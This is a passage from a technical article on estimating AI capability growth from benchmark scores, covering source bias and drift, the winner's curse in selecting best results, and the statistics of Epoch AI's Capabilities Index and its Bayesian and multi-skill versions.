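An estimate of bias also has random error. The gap between two testers' scores for the same model contains both testers' errors, so its s.d. is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3-point bias being estimated. Averaging over *n* independent pairs reduces the s.d. to 4.5/√*n*. With about nine pairs, the s.d. is 1.5, so a bias of 3 is two standard deviations from zero. Even then, the estimate would fall below two standard deviations about half the time, because it varies around 3. The analyst needs about 18 pairs for an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold.

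These numbers assume that the errors in each pair are independent of those in the others. If a developer uses the same unusual prompt on nine benchmarks, the nine gaps share part of their error and give less information than nine independent gaps would. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020), similarly warns that simple averaging makes a pollster's bias look more precisely known than it is, because each poll also has non-sampling errors of its own. But two testers who use the same questions share some sampling error, which cancels out of the gap and makes each pair more informative.

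The correction therefore makes the estimated growth rate right on average but more variable. The table shows how the three methods would perform if both testers repeated their work many times with new random errors. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation.

| Method | Average rate | Error from bias | S.d. of the rate | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
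| Plain regression | 16.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 16.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Weighting and bias correction | 15.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The s.d. in the last row comes from combining the growth that each tester recorded. The difference between the two independent scores has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and the difference between the two developers' scores has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32. Weighting each difference by the inverse of its variance gives a combined variance of 6.4 and an s.d. of 2.5.

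With a single overlapping pair and a bias of only 3 points, the estimated growth rate is slightly more accurate without the correction. Adding a pair from another model that both testers have measured makes the two methods about equally accurate, and with nine pairs the total error of the corrected rate falls to 2.1. Waiting until the bias is statistically significant would be a mistake, because the correction becomes worthwhile long before then. The correction also protects against large biases. If the developers overstated their results by 10 points, weighting alone would put the growth rate 3.9 points too high on average, while the corrected rate would be no less accurate than with a 3-point bias.

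An acceleration is much harder to measure. If growth may differ between the two years, we can estimate the first year's growth only from the independent tester's scores and the second year's only from the developers' scores. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of 8 + 32 = 40, or a standard deviation of 6.3 points. A true speed-up from 15 to 18 points a year would be too small to detect against that noise, even if both biases were constant.

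### Why drift and growth cannot be separated

So far the developers' bias has been constant, but it could also grow, perhaps because they get better at finding favourable settings. If it rises from 3 points in year 1 to 6 in year 2, they report scores of 118 and 136, which is growth of 18 points instead of 15.

In symbols, let capability be *a* + *gt*, where *g* is the true growth rate, and let the developers' bias be *b* + *dt*, where *d* is the drift. Random error aside, the developers' score is

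> (*a* + *gt*) + (*b* + *dt*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*g* + *d*)*t*

The developers' scores provide information only about the sum *g* + *d*, no matter how many the developers publish. Here the sum is 18, which could mean growth of 15 with a drift of 3, growth of 18 with no drift, or growth of 12 with a drift of 6.

A second source helps only if the analyst assumes something about its drift. If the independent tester's bias drifts by *c* points a year, its scores determine *g* + *c*, and comparing the two sources gives *d* − *c*, the difference between their drifts. Adding any number *k* to *g* and subtracting it from both *c* and *d* leaves *g* + *c* and *g* + *d* unchanged, so every expected score stays the same. The argument works for any number of sources and for drift of any shape, since one can add any curve to the latent trend and subtract it from every bias. It also holds when every source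 measures every model in every year, because more tests and more overlap reduce the random error but cannot determine *k*.

To get a growth rate, the analyst has to make an assumption, usually that the reference source does not drift, just as demographers assume that complete registration stays complete. If *c* is zero in the example, the independent scores give *g* = 15, and the developers' scores then give *d* = 3. The developers' scores are used only to estimate their own bias and drift, so they contribute nothing to the estimate of *g*, and its s.d. rises from 2.5 to 2.8, the value for the independent tester alone. Because the independent tester has no score for year 2, the estimate for that year is extrapolated from its line.

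Measuring the drift of one source against another also takes many overlapping scores. With one pair in year 1 and one in year 2, the measured change in the gap has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Detecting a drift of 3 points a year at two standard deviations would take about 18 pairs in each year. If the two sets of pairs were three years apart, the gap would have changed by 9 points, and two pairs in each set would be enough.

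Analysts can also assume that drift is probably small, rather than zero. Suppose an analyst believes that each of four testers' drifts is probably within about 2 points a year of zero (a standard deviation of 2) and unrelated to the others. With unlimited data, the four drifts would partly cancel, and the uncertainty about the growth rate would be 2/√4, or 1 point a year. If all four testers drift together, for example because they all adopt better scaffolds, the drifts don't cancel and the uncertainty remains at 2 points a year.

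Poll analysts face the same limit. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) estimated how the bias of one pollster, Reid Research, had changed in 2017, but only relative to the other pollsters' estimates of voting intentions. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) describes a model that includes errors common to all pollsters, among them a linear trend over time. The model can estimate these shared errors because it compares past polls with election results. AI testers have no equivalent record of true capability to check their scores against.

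### The best of several noisy scores

One common cause of drift is that developers try several settings and publish the highest score. This can happen without dishonesty or a change in any single test. The published score is too high on average, even if every individual score is unbiased, because the highest of several scores is never below any particular one of them and is often above it. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives it for randomised experiments from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

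The more settings a tester tries, the more the best score overstates the true one on average. If the settings are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an average overstatement of 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two, 1.16 for the best of five, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.00 for the best of 27. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five results is therefore 2.3 points too high on average.

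If a developer always publishes the best score from five settings, the bias is constant and doesn't affect the growth rate. But if developers go from one setting to five over two years, the bias rises from 0 to 2.3 points, which adds about 1.2 points a year to the apparent growth. Keeping up that pace would require ever more settings, since going from five to 25 over the next two years would add only 0.8 points a year.

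Two things make the effect smaller in practice. The first is that settings may really differ in quality, in which case the highest score partly reflects a better setting. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case:

> expected overstatement = *κ* × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of the random error, *s* is the standard deviation of the true differences between settings, and *κ* is the expected maximum for the number of tries, which is 1.16 for five. With *e* = 2 and no true differences, the overstatement is 2.3 points, as before. If *s* is also 2, the overstatement falls to 1.6 points, and the chosen setting is really 1.6 points better than the average one, though this gain comes from the setting and not from a better model.

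Variants of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. An error shared by all five results moves them up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one the developer selects. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the overstatement is √(1 − *ρ*) times what it would be with independent errors. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that a significance test has to treat 27 correlated variants as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

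The correlation itself is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen examined five variants of a small Qwen model on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Over all questions together, the correlation between variants was 0.90, but for the average of the two benchmark scores it was only 0.46. GSM8K has less than a tenth of the questions, so its score is much noisier and accounts for 91% of the random variation in the average. The variants also agreed less on it. With a correlation of 0.90, going from one setting to five over two years would add about 0.4 points a year in the example. With 0.46, it would add about 0.9. (The higher figure is not always wrong. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects in MMLU, instead of the individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation for the average score rose to 0.92.)

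Hu and Tang measured the overstatement under repeated selection. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, score each new version on a small set of questions, and keep the best one if it beat the current version. They then compared the final score with the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Part of the apparently steady improvement came from keeping versions that had scored well by luck.

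Developers can select among whole models in the same way, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents for Meta's Llama 4. Analysts who study the frontier also select among models, even if every published score is unbiased. Ho and colleagues, for example, fit their growth rate to the models they estimated to be the most capable at release. A model whose estimate is too high by chance is more likely to count as a record than an equally good model whose estimate is too low.

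This bias grows as more companies release leading models of nearly the same capability. If two models are equally capable and their estimates each have an s.d. of 2, the higher estimate overstates the frontier by 1.1 points on average. If one model is really 5 points better, the average overstatement is only 0.04 points, because the better model nearly always has the higher estimate. With one leading model in year 0 and five equally good ones in year 2, the bias adds 1.2 points a year to the estimated trend, the same amount as the growing number of settings.

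The remedy is to measure the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An analyst of frontier models could likewise use one set of benchmarks to decide which models hold the record and another to estimate how capable they are, but would then have fewer scores for each step.

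## Epoch AI's single scale for 38 benchmarks

Real testers report scores on particular benchmarks, not capability directly as in the worked example, and 60% on a hard benchmark can be better than 90% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore had to put the benchmarks on a common scale before they could estimate a rate. They fitted one equation to their 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index still uses that equation.

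### Capability, difficulty and slope

The equation predicts an AI model's score on a benchmark:

> score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the AI model's capability score, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each AI model has one *C* across all its benchmarks, and each benchmark has one *D* and one *α* across all the AI models tested on it.

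A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a low slope, because AI models master it gradually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two examples from the current index, both with a difficulty of 145.4:

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The best AI models have recently gained 14 points a year. At that pace, the same rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

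The equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Testers normally apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores alone don't determine the capabilities. Adding 5 to every *C* and every *D* leaves each difference *C* − *D*, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Halving every *C* and *D* while doubling every slope doesn't change the predictions either. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, and two fits to slightly different data could produce numbers that look incompatible.

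Ho and colleagues remove both ambiguities by pinning one benchmark, WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Zero is then the capability at which the equation predicts a score of 50% on WinoGrande, and each further unit multiplies the predicted ratio of right to wrong answers there by about 2.7. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The choice of WinoGrande is arbitrary, but pinning other benchmarks instead hardly changed the estimates. (The index pins two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.)

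Fixing the scale with one benchmark works only if overlapping results connect that benchmark to all the others. If some AI models had been tested only on old benchmarks and the rest only on new ones, WinoGrande would set the zero and the unit for the old group but not for the new one. Ho and colleagues therefore require every AI model to have results on at least four benchmarks. When they loosened this rule, most capability estimates changed little, but more of them were implausibly high or low. The rule doesn't depend on a benchmark's age, so an AI model with results on four old benchmarks meets it without helping to connect old benchmarks to new ones.

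With WinoGrande pinned, 253 unknowns remain: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes. There are about five scores for each unknown. A least squares regression estimates the unknowns by minimising the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It includes regularization, a small penalty on large values. The penalty matters most for benchmarks on which every AI model scores close to 0%. For these, a difficulty of 10 predicts almost the same scores as a difficulty of 20, and the penalty favours the less extreme value.

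### The data model inside the fit

Ho and colleagues don't set out a data model, but fitting by least squares amounts to assuming that all 1,324 scores have the same observation variance. A gap of five percentage points counts the same wherever it occurs. The fit treats scores from the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself the same as scores from outside sources. It also treats large and small benchmarks the same, although a score of 50% has a sampling error of 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, which has 16,000 questions, and 5 points on a benchmark with 100 questions.

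Ignoring the number of questions probably does little harm. In cross-validation, Ho and colleagues' predictions of scores left out of the fit were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Most of that error must come from other causes, such as differences in setup and AI models with uneven skills. Ignoring the source of a score is more serious, because some setups can raise scores much more than others.

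The fit has no term for source bias, but the estimated benchmark difficulties can absorb some of it. If one source supplies every score on a benchmark and overstates them all to the same degree, the fit will underestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and the capability estimates will hardly change. Bias that differs between AI models on the same benchmark will distort those estimates more. For instance, if one AI model's score is a generous result from its developer and another's is a strict result from an independent tester, the fit will overestimate the first AI model's capability relative to the second's. If the bias grows over time, the fit will overestimate the capabilities of newer AI models, and the estimated growth rate will be too high.

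Ho and colleagues tested whether developers were tuning AI models to publicised benchmarks or reporting results selectively. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with ten on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (the average p-value was 0.22). The comparison measures an average gap between the two groups, so it provides little evidence about whether any source's bias changed over the years.

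Epoch's fit doesn't use release dates. In the UN's child mortality model, the process model pulls each year's estimate towards those of neighbouring years. Epoch estimates each AI model's capability only from benchmark scores, so if the estimates follow a straight line over time, the statistical method didn't impose it. The drawback is that when an AI model has few or noisy scores, the fit can't improve its estimate using the models released just before and after it.

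The process model is fitted afterwards, in a second regression that draws a straight line through the estimated capabilities of the AI models that set a record when they came out. This regression treats the estimates as exact measurements. Independent errors still scatter the points around the line, which widens the interval for the rate, but shared errors do not. For example, if an error in the newest benchmarks' estimated difficulties makes the capability estimates drift upwards by a total of 0.1 units over two and a half years, the slope rises by 0.04 units a year while the scatter stays the same.

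The error bars for single AI models don't solve this problem. They show how far one model's estimated capability can move before the fit's total error rises by 5%. This indicates how tightly the scores constrain the estimate, but the range has no stated probability of containing the true value. For its 2026 trend, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 bootstrap samples, which are alternative sets of index values that reflect the uncertainty in the scores. Its interval for the rate therefore includes errors that models share because they took the same benchmarks, but not a bias that affects a source's scores in every sample.

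### Half a unit a year

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Based on the two AI models whose scores the index fixes, one unit equals about 24 index points, so the estimate is about 13 index points a year. It doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

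The choice of period affects the estimate more. The main estimate uses data from 2023 onwards. Including about 100 earlier scores lowers the rate to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. Progress may really have been slower in the earlier years, and the same data contain a possible break in the trend in 2024.

The start date could also have made the trend line steeper. The paper's values rise by 1.05 units in the 2.4 years from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025), or 0.44 a year, which is less than the fitted rate. In a dataset that begins in January 2023, the first models count as record-setters however weak they are, and a weak model at the start makes the line steeper. Meta's LLaMA-65B came out in February 2023, three weeks before GPT-4, and Epoch AI now puts it at 110 on the index, 16 points below GPT-4. Epoch AI's later analysis begins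 with GPT-4, which it judged to be the first genuine frontier model in the data.

To make the units more concrete, Ho and colleagues compared them with the time horizons used by the evaluation organisation METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the AI models with both figures, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, which means that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the log time horizon. This is weaker support than it may seem, because any two quantities that climb steadily over the same years will correlate. However, scores on single benchmarks also climbed, yet their median R² was only 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

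The fitted conversion is

> time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

A rise of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6. The doubling time is therefore 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55), or 4.1 months, and the two ends of the interval for the rate give 5.0 and 3.4 months. The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about five months, but a footnote gives the correct figure of about four. After three years, a time horizon that doubles every 4.1 months is three times as long as one that doubles every five.

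### Precision near the floor and the ceiling

A score of 97% gives much less information about capability than a score of 50%, and the equation shows how much less. A small change in capability changes the score *s* by *α* × *s*(1 − *s*) times as much. Turned round, this gives the error in capability that results from an error in the score:

> error in *C* = error in *s* / (*α* × *s*(1 − *s*))

At a score of 50%, *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25. At 97% it is 0.029, so the same error in the score causes an error in capability that is 8.6 times as large. On ARC-AGI, a score error of five percentage points causes an error of about 1 index point in the middle of the range and about 8 at 97%. At 14 points a year, those errors are equivalent to less than one month and about seven months of progress.

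Sampling error (binomial noise) is proportional to √(*s*(1 − *s*)), so it shrinks as the score *s* approaches 0% or 100%, which offsets part of the loss. The table gives the error in capability as a multiple of the error at a score of 50%.

| Score | With constant noise | With binomial noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% or 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 90% or 10% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 97% or 3% | 8.6 | 2.9 |
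| 99% or 1% | 25 | 5.0 |

The least squares fit assumes the same amount of noise at every score, so a score of 97% has only about 1/74 of the influence on an AI model's estimated capability that a score of 50% has on the same benchmark. If it assumed binomial noise, the figure would be about 1/9. The true figure is probably between the two, because errors from faulty answer keys and differences in setup need not shrink near the ceiling as sampling error does. If so, the fit gives too little weight to high and low scores, but this keeps saturated benchmarks from distorting the results.

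An AI model's capability is hard to estimate when all of its scores are close to 0% or 100%. In data that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. The first benchmark was nearly too easy for GPT-4 and the second far too hard, so the two scores together give only an imprecise estimate of its capability.

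Estimates of a new benchmark's difficulty have the same problem. A score of 5% implies *α*(*C* − *D*) is about −2.9. If the slope is 3, the benchmark lies about one unit above the AI model, and if the slope is 1.5, it lies about two units above. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach the benchmark's midpoint in 1.8 years in the first case and 3.6 years in the second. Telling the two slopes apart requires higher scores, and a new benchmark has few or none. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. FrontierMath's Tier 4 later went from nearly unsolved to nearly full marks in fourteen months, which is consistent with that suspicion.

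This weakness affects the most recent part of the trend. As AI models approach the maximum score on older benchmarks, a new model's position depends increasingly on benchmarks whose difficulty and slope are still uncertain. An error in those estimates shifts all the newest models together, which would appear in the second regression as a change in the rate of progress.

### The case for a simple model

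Ho and colleagues know that AI capability isn't a single number. They chose the simplest version because few people had tried to stitch benchmarks together, and they wanted to find out whether it would give informative results. Epoch AI points out that, unlike the usual leaderboards, it needs no new tests and no users to vote on answers. The calculation takes a few seconds. The ranking is plausible, with GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4.5. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation's predictions track the actual scores well, with an average R² of 0.81.

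A single number hides differences between AI models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. The differences remain large at today's frontier. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the index restricted to mathematics and 164 on one restricted to software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the software engineering version with 167. GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, so adding several mathematics benchmarks to the index would make the frontier appear to jump.

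Errors in the benchmarks cause a different distortion by lowering the highest score an AI model can reach. The 2025 fit used a ceiling of 100% for every benchmark, but the index now corrects for known errors. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which leaves a maximum score of 57%. Correcting for this raises a raw score of 40% to 70%, which moves the AI model from below the benchmark's midpoint to well above it.

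The weighting of benchmarks is also partly arbitrary. Splitting MMLU into two benchmarks of similar difficulty would double the weight of its questions in the fit, even if every AI model's answers stayed the same. The current index counts ARC-AGI-1 separately from ARC-AGI-2, and FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 separately from Tier 4. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the equation to individual questions instead, which would remove the problem but exclude the many benchmarks that publish only totals.

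### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

A more fundamental objection is that the equation, not the scores, determines the size of a step on the scale. Taking the exponential of every capability changes the values for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 from 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65 to 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2. The two steps between them were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.56, but now the second is about twice the first. If the S-curves are redrawn to match, the new scale predicts exactly the same score for every AI model on every benchmark. Yet a straight line rising 0.55 units a year has become an exponential curve growing 73% a year.

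The original scale has equal steps only under the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, differing only in its position and steepness. The data don't strongly favour that shape, since Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that stop abruptly at 0% and 100%, and these fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. With straight lines, a gain of three percentage points near the ceiling represents no more capability than the same gain in the middle, while with the S-curve it represents several times as much. Overlap between benchmarks reduces this disagreement, because a gain near the ceiling of one benchmark often falls in the middle of another.

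Epoch AI accepts part of the objection. It describes the index as linear, so that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though there is no independent measure of impressiveness to test this against. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When the index launched, for example, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

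Any such change of scale preserves the order of the AI models and the finding that the frontier keeps rising. But it can change whether progress looks steady or appears to be speeding up, so a claim of either depends on accepting the scale's steps as equal. Analysts can still use the index to compare rates between periods if they agree on a scale in advance and treat "points per year" as a convention. A change in the trend is more convincing if it also appears on a measure with its own unit.

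### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI has since extended the fit to 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models, and has replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, which shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, as binomial noise does. The Bayesian model still has no term for source bias and still does not use release dates.

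When GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, its closest rival, Claude Fable 5.1, was two points lower in Lee's figures. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places by November. A two-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty. In the data from 1 September, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, and three other AI models scored within 1.5 points of it.

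These intervals describe an AI model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no interval because their values are fixed. The interval is only 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores close to GPT-5, but 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and more than 30 for some weak AI models from 2023. The gap between the two fixed models also sets the unit, so if the benchmarks understate that gap, every rate in index points would be too high by the same proportion. The ratio between the rates of two periods, such as 14 points a year against 6, would stay the same.

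## Bayesian versions of the Epoch index

A least squares fit returns the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores are closest to the observed ones, while a Bayesian fit returns a probability distribution over all possible sets. This distribution, called the posterior, combines the prior, which is how plausible each set is before seeing the scores, with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed scores if that set were true.

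This distribution has hundreds of unknowns and can't be written as a formula, so a computer draws a few thousand sets of values from it. Each set contains a capability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. An analyst can calculate a quantity such as the frontier's growth rate or the gap between two AI models in each set, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty in that quantity.

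Posterior draws make it easier to compare models. In its data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 (90% interval 140.9–143.7) and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6–147.3). The intervals overlap, and they don't show how likely it is that Gemini is better. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the probability is about 88%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both models were tested on the same benchmarks, part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the probability is about 94%. With posterior draws, the probability is the share of draws in which Gemini scores higher.

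Posterior draws don't remove the winner's curse, however. If two AI models are equally good and the error in each estimated score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher estimate overstates the best model's score by 1.1 points on average. Picking the higher score separately in each draw raises this to 1.6 points if the priors are flat, because the draws add noise to estimates that are already noisy.

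### The current index

Alexander Barry had posted a Bayesian version of the index by the end of August 2026. According to his Epoch AI staff profile, Barry is a former statistician who leads the work on the index. He and Emilia Álvarez wrote the 4 November report on changing the official method, which cites better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between AI models as gains. The other important addition for estimating a growth rate is an error term whose size differs by benchmark.

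The S-curve is the same as in the original least squares fit. If it predicts a score of *μ*, the actual score follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1, with mean *μ* and

> standard deviation = 2*q* × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*))

Here *q* is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If *q* is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. A test with 25 independent questions would have the same sampling error. Most benchmarks have far more questions, so noise this large must come mainly from non-sampling error and from differences in skill that a single capability score misses.

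Epoch AI sets these priors:

| Unknown | Prior | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability and difficulty | Flat over a very wide range | The scores determine almost everything |
| Slope | Log-normal, with a spread estimated from the data | Benchmarks with few scores get a slope near the typical one |
| Noise level | Log-normal around a typical level, itself probably near 10 percentage points | Benchmarks with few scores get a noise level near the typical one |

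The last two priors work like the prior in the UN's child mortality model that treats the biases of similar surveys as draws from a common distribution.

The published value is the average over all draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI rescales each draw separately to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their fixed values, so uncertainty about the distance between those two models becomes uncertainty in every other model's score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5. In a draw where the two fixed models are 5% closer together before rescaling, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 175.3.

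The record of 174 came out a week after the report on the new method. Bogaart and colleagues describe it as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line would have reached only about 168 by early November, but it came from the old fit. The difference between 174 and Astra's September value of 166 also includes the effect of the change in method, so a fair comparison would use values from the current fit for both.

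In the new method, Epoch AI changes scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting, because the Beta distribution can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. This step has a surprisingly large effect at the top of the scale, and Tim H (2026) objected to it in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the formula, if the noise level is 10 points and an AI model gets a perfect score, entering 99.9% gives a best-fitting expected score of 98.8%, while entering 99.99% gives 99.3%. That is a gap of 2.3 index points on a benchmark with the slope of ARC-AGI, and 6 points on one with the slope of WeirdML. Other results would pull the AI model's estimate back towards the middle, but less than one might hope, because a score of 97% has about a fifth of the influence of a score of 50% at this noise level, compared with 1/74 under least squares. Perfect scores are also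 most common among the newest AI models, so the choice of replacement value affects the recent end of the trend most.

Epoch AI now includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Previously, any four scores were enough, even near-perfect ones that put hardly any upper limit on the model's capability.

Many AI models come in variants that differ in how long they reason before answering. Epoch AI publishes one value per model, using the model's best score on each benchmark. This can overstate the model's ability, just as picking the best of several settings can.

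### Four skills instead of one

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to a single scale of AI capability. It treated groups such as crowd workers or scientists with PhDs as if they were AI models, using the scores that benchmark papers report for them. Across all benchmarks, the average human came out as more capable than the domain experts, which shows the limits of a single capability score.

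This result arose because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, while experts had mostly taken science exams. Common-sense tests are easy for people but were long hard for AI. The fit infers a benchmark's difficulty from all its test-takers, most of them AI models, so high scores on these tests counted as signs of great capability. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with plausible made-up ones, most expert groups moved back above the average human. In its main analysis, the lab dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks, which restored the expected order and put domain experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

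In September 2026 the lab published a version with four skills, which it built on Barry's. Each test-taker has four abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₄, and each benchmark has four positive loadings, *λ*₁ to *λ*₄, which state how much each skill counts. With *d* for difficulty and *g* for the score that blind guessing would get, the expected score is

> *g* + (1 − *g*) × σ(*λ*₁*θ*₁ + *λ*₂*θ*₂ + *λ*₃*θ*₃ + *λ*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)

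The actual score varies around this value with Beta-distributed error, and each benchmark has its own noise level. The lab fixed *g*, the score expected from guessing, in advance, at 25% for an exam with four options. The choice of *g* affects estimated growth rates. The step from GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9% to GPT-4's 86.4% is 2.1 units on an S-curve that starts at zero but 2.6 on one that starts at 25%, because GPT-3 scored only 18.9 percentage points above guessing.

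Adding up the skills lets a strong one make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the computation never converged. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

The lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- Fluid Intelligence, for abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
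- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, for science exams and FrontierMath.
- Agentic Capabilities, for long tasks such as software projects.
- Legacy QA, for old question-answering tests.

Nine human groups took part in the fit as test-takers, and so did every reasoning variant of every AI model, with its own scores.

### How much the priors carry

The fit had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Worse, different combinations of abilities and loadings can predict exactly the same scores. Suppose there are two skills, and two benchmarks with loadings of (1, 2) and (1, 3). An AI model with abilities (2, 1) gets weighted sums of 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. Now change the loadings to (1, 1) and (1, 2) and the abilities to (3, 1). The sums are still 4 and 5, so the expected scores are the same.

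The two descriptions imply different amounts of progress. If a later AI model has abilities (2, 2) in the first description, the first skill has not improved. In the second description, the same AI model has abilities (4, 2), so the first skill has risen from 3 to 4. More accurate scores from the same two benchmarks would not show which description is right.

The lab dealt with this by adding two assumptions. The first is an ordering of the human groups. For example, domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The fit can't violate this ordering, but the ordering doesn't set the size of the gaps. The second assumption is that each release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is likely to be better than the one before, by more if more time has passed. The scores can outweigh this second assumption.

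The lab ran the computation ten or twelve times for each version and checked whether the runs agreed. It also compared how well the versions predicted single scores left out of the fit. The table gives each version's difference from the final version in total log probability, with its standard error.

| Version | Different sets of skills found | Predictive accuracy relative to final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
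| One skill | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Four skills, neither assumption | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four skills, human ordering only | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Three skills, both assumptions | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four skills, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Ordering the human groups did not improve the predictions. The gain of about 107 came with the assumption about releases, which also made all the runs give the same set of skills.

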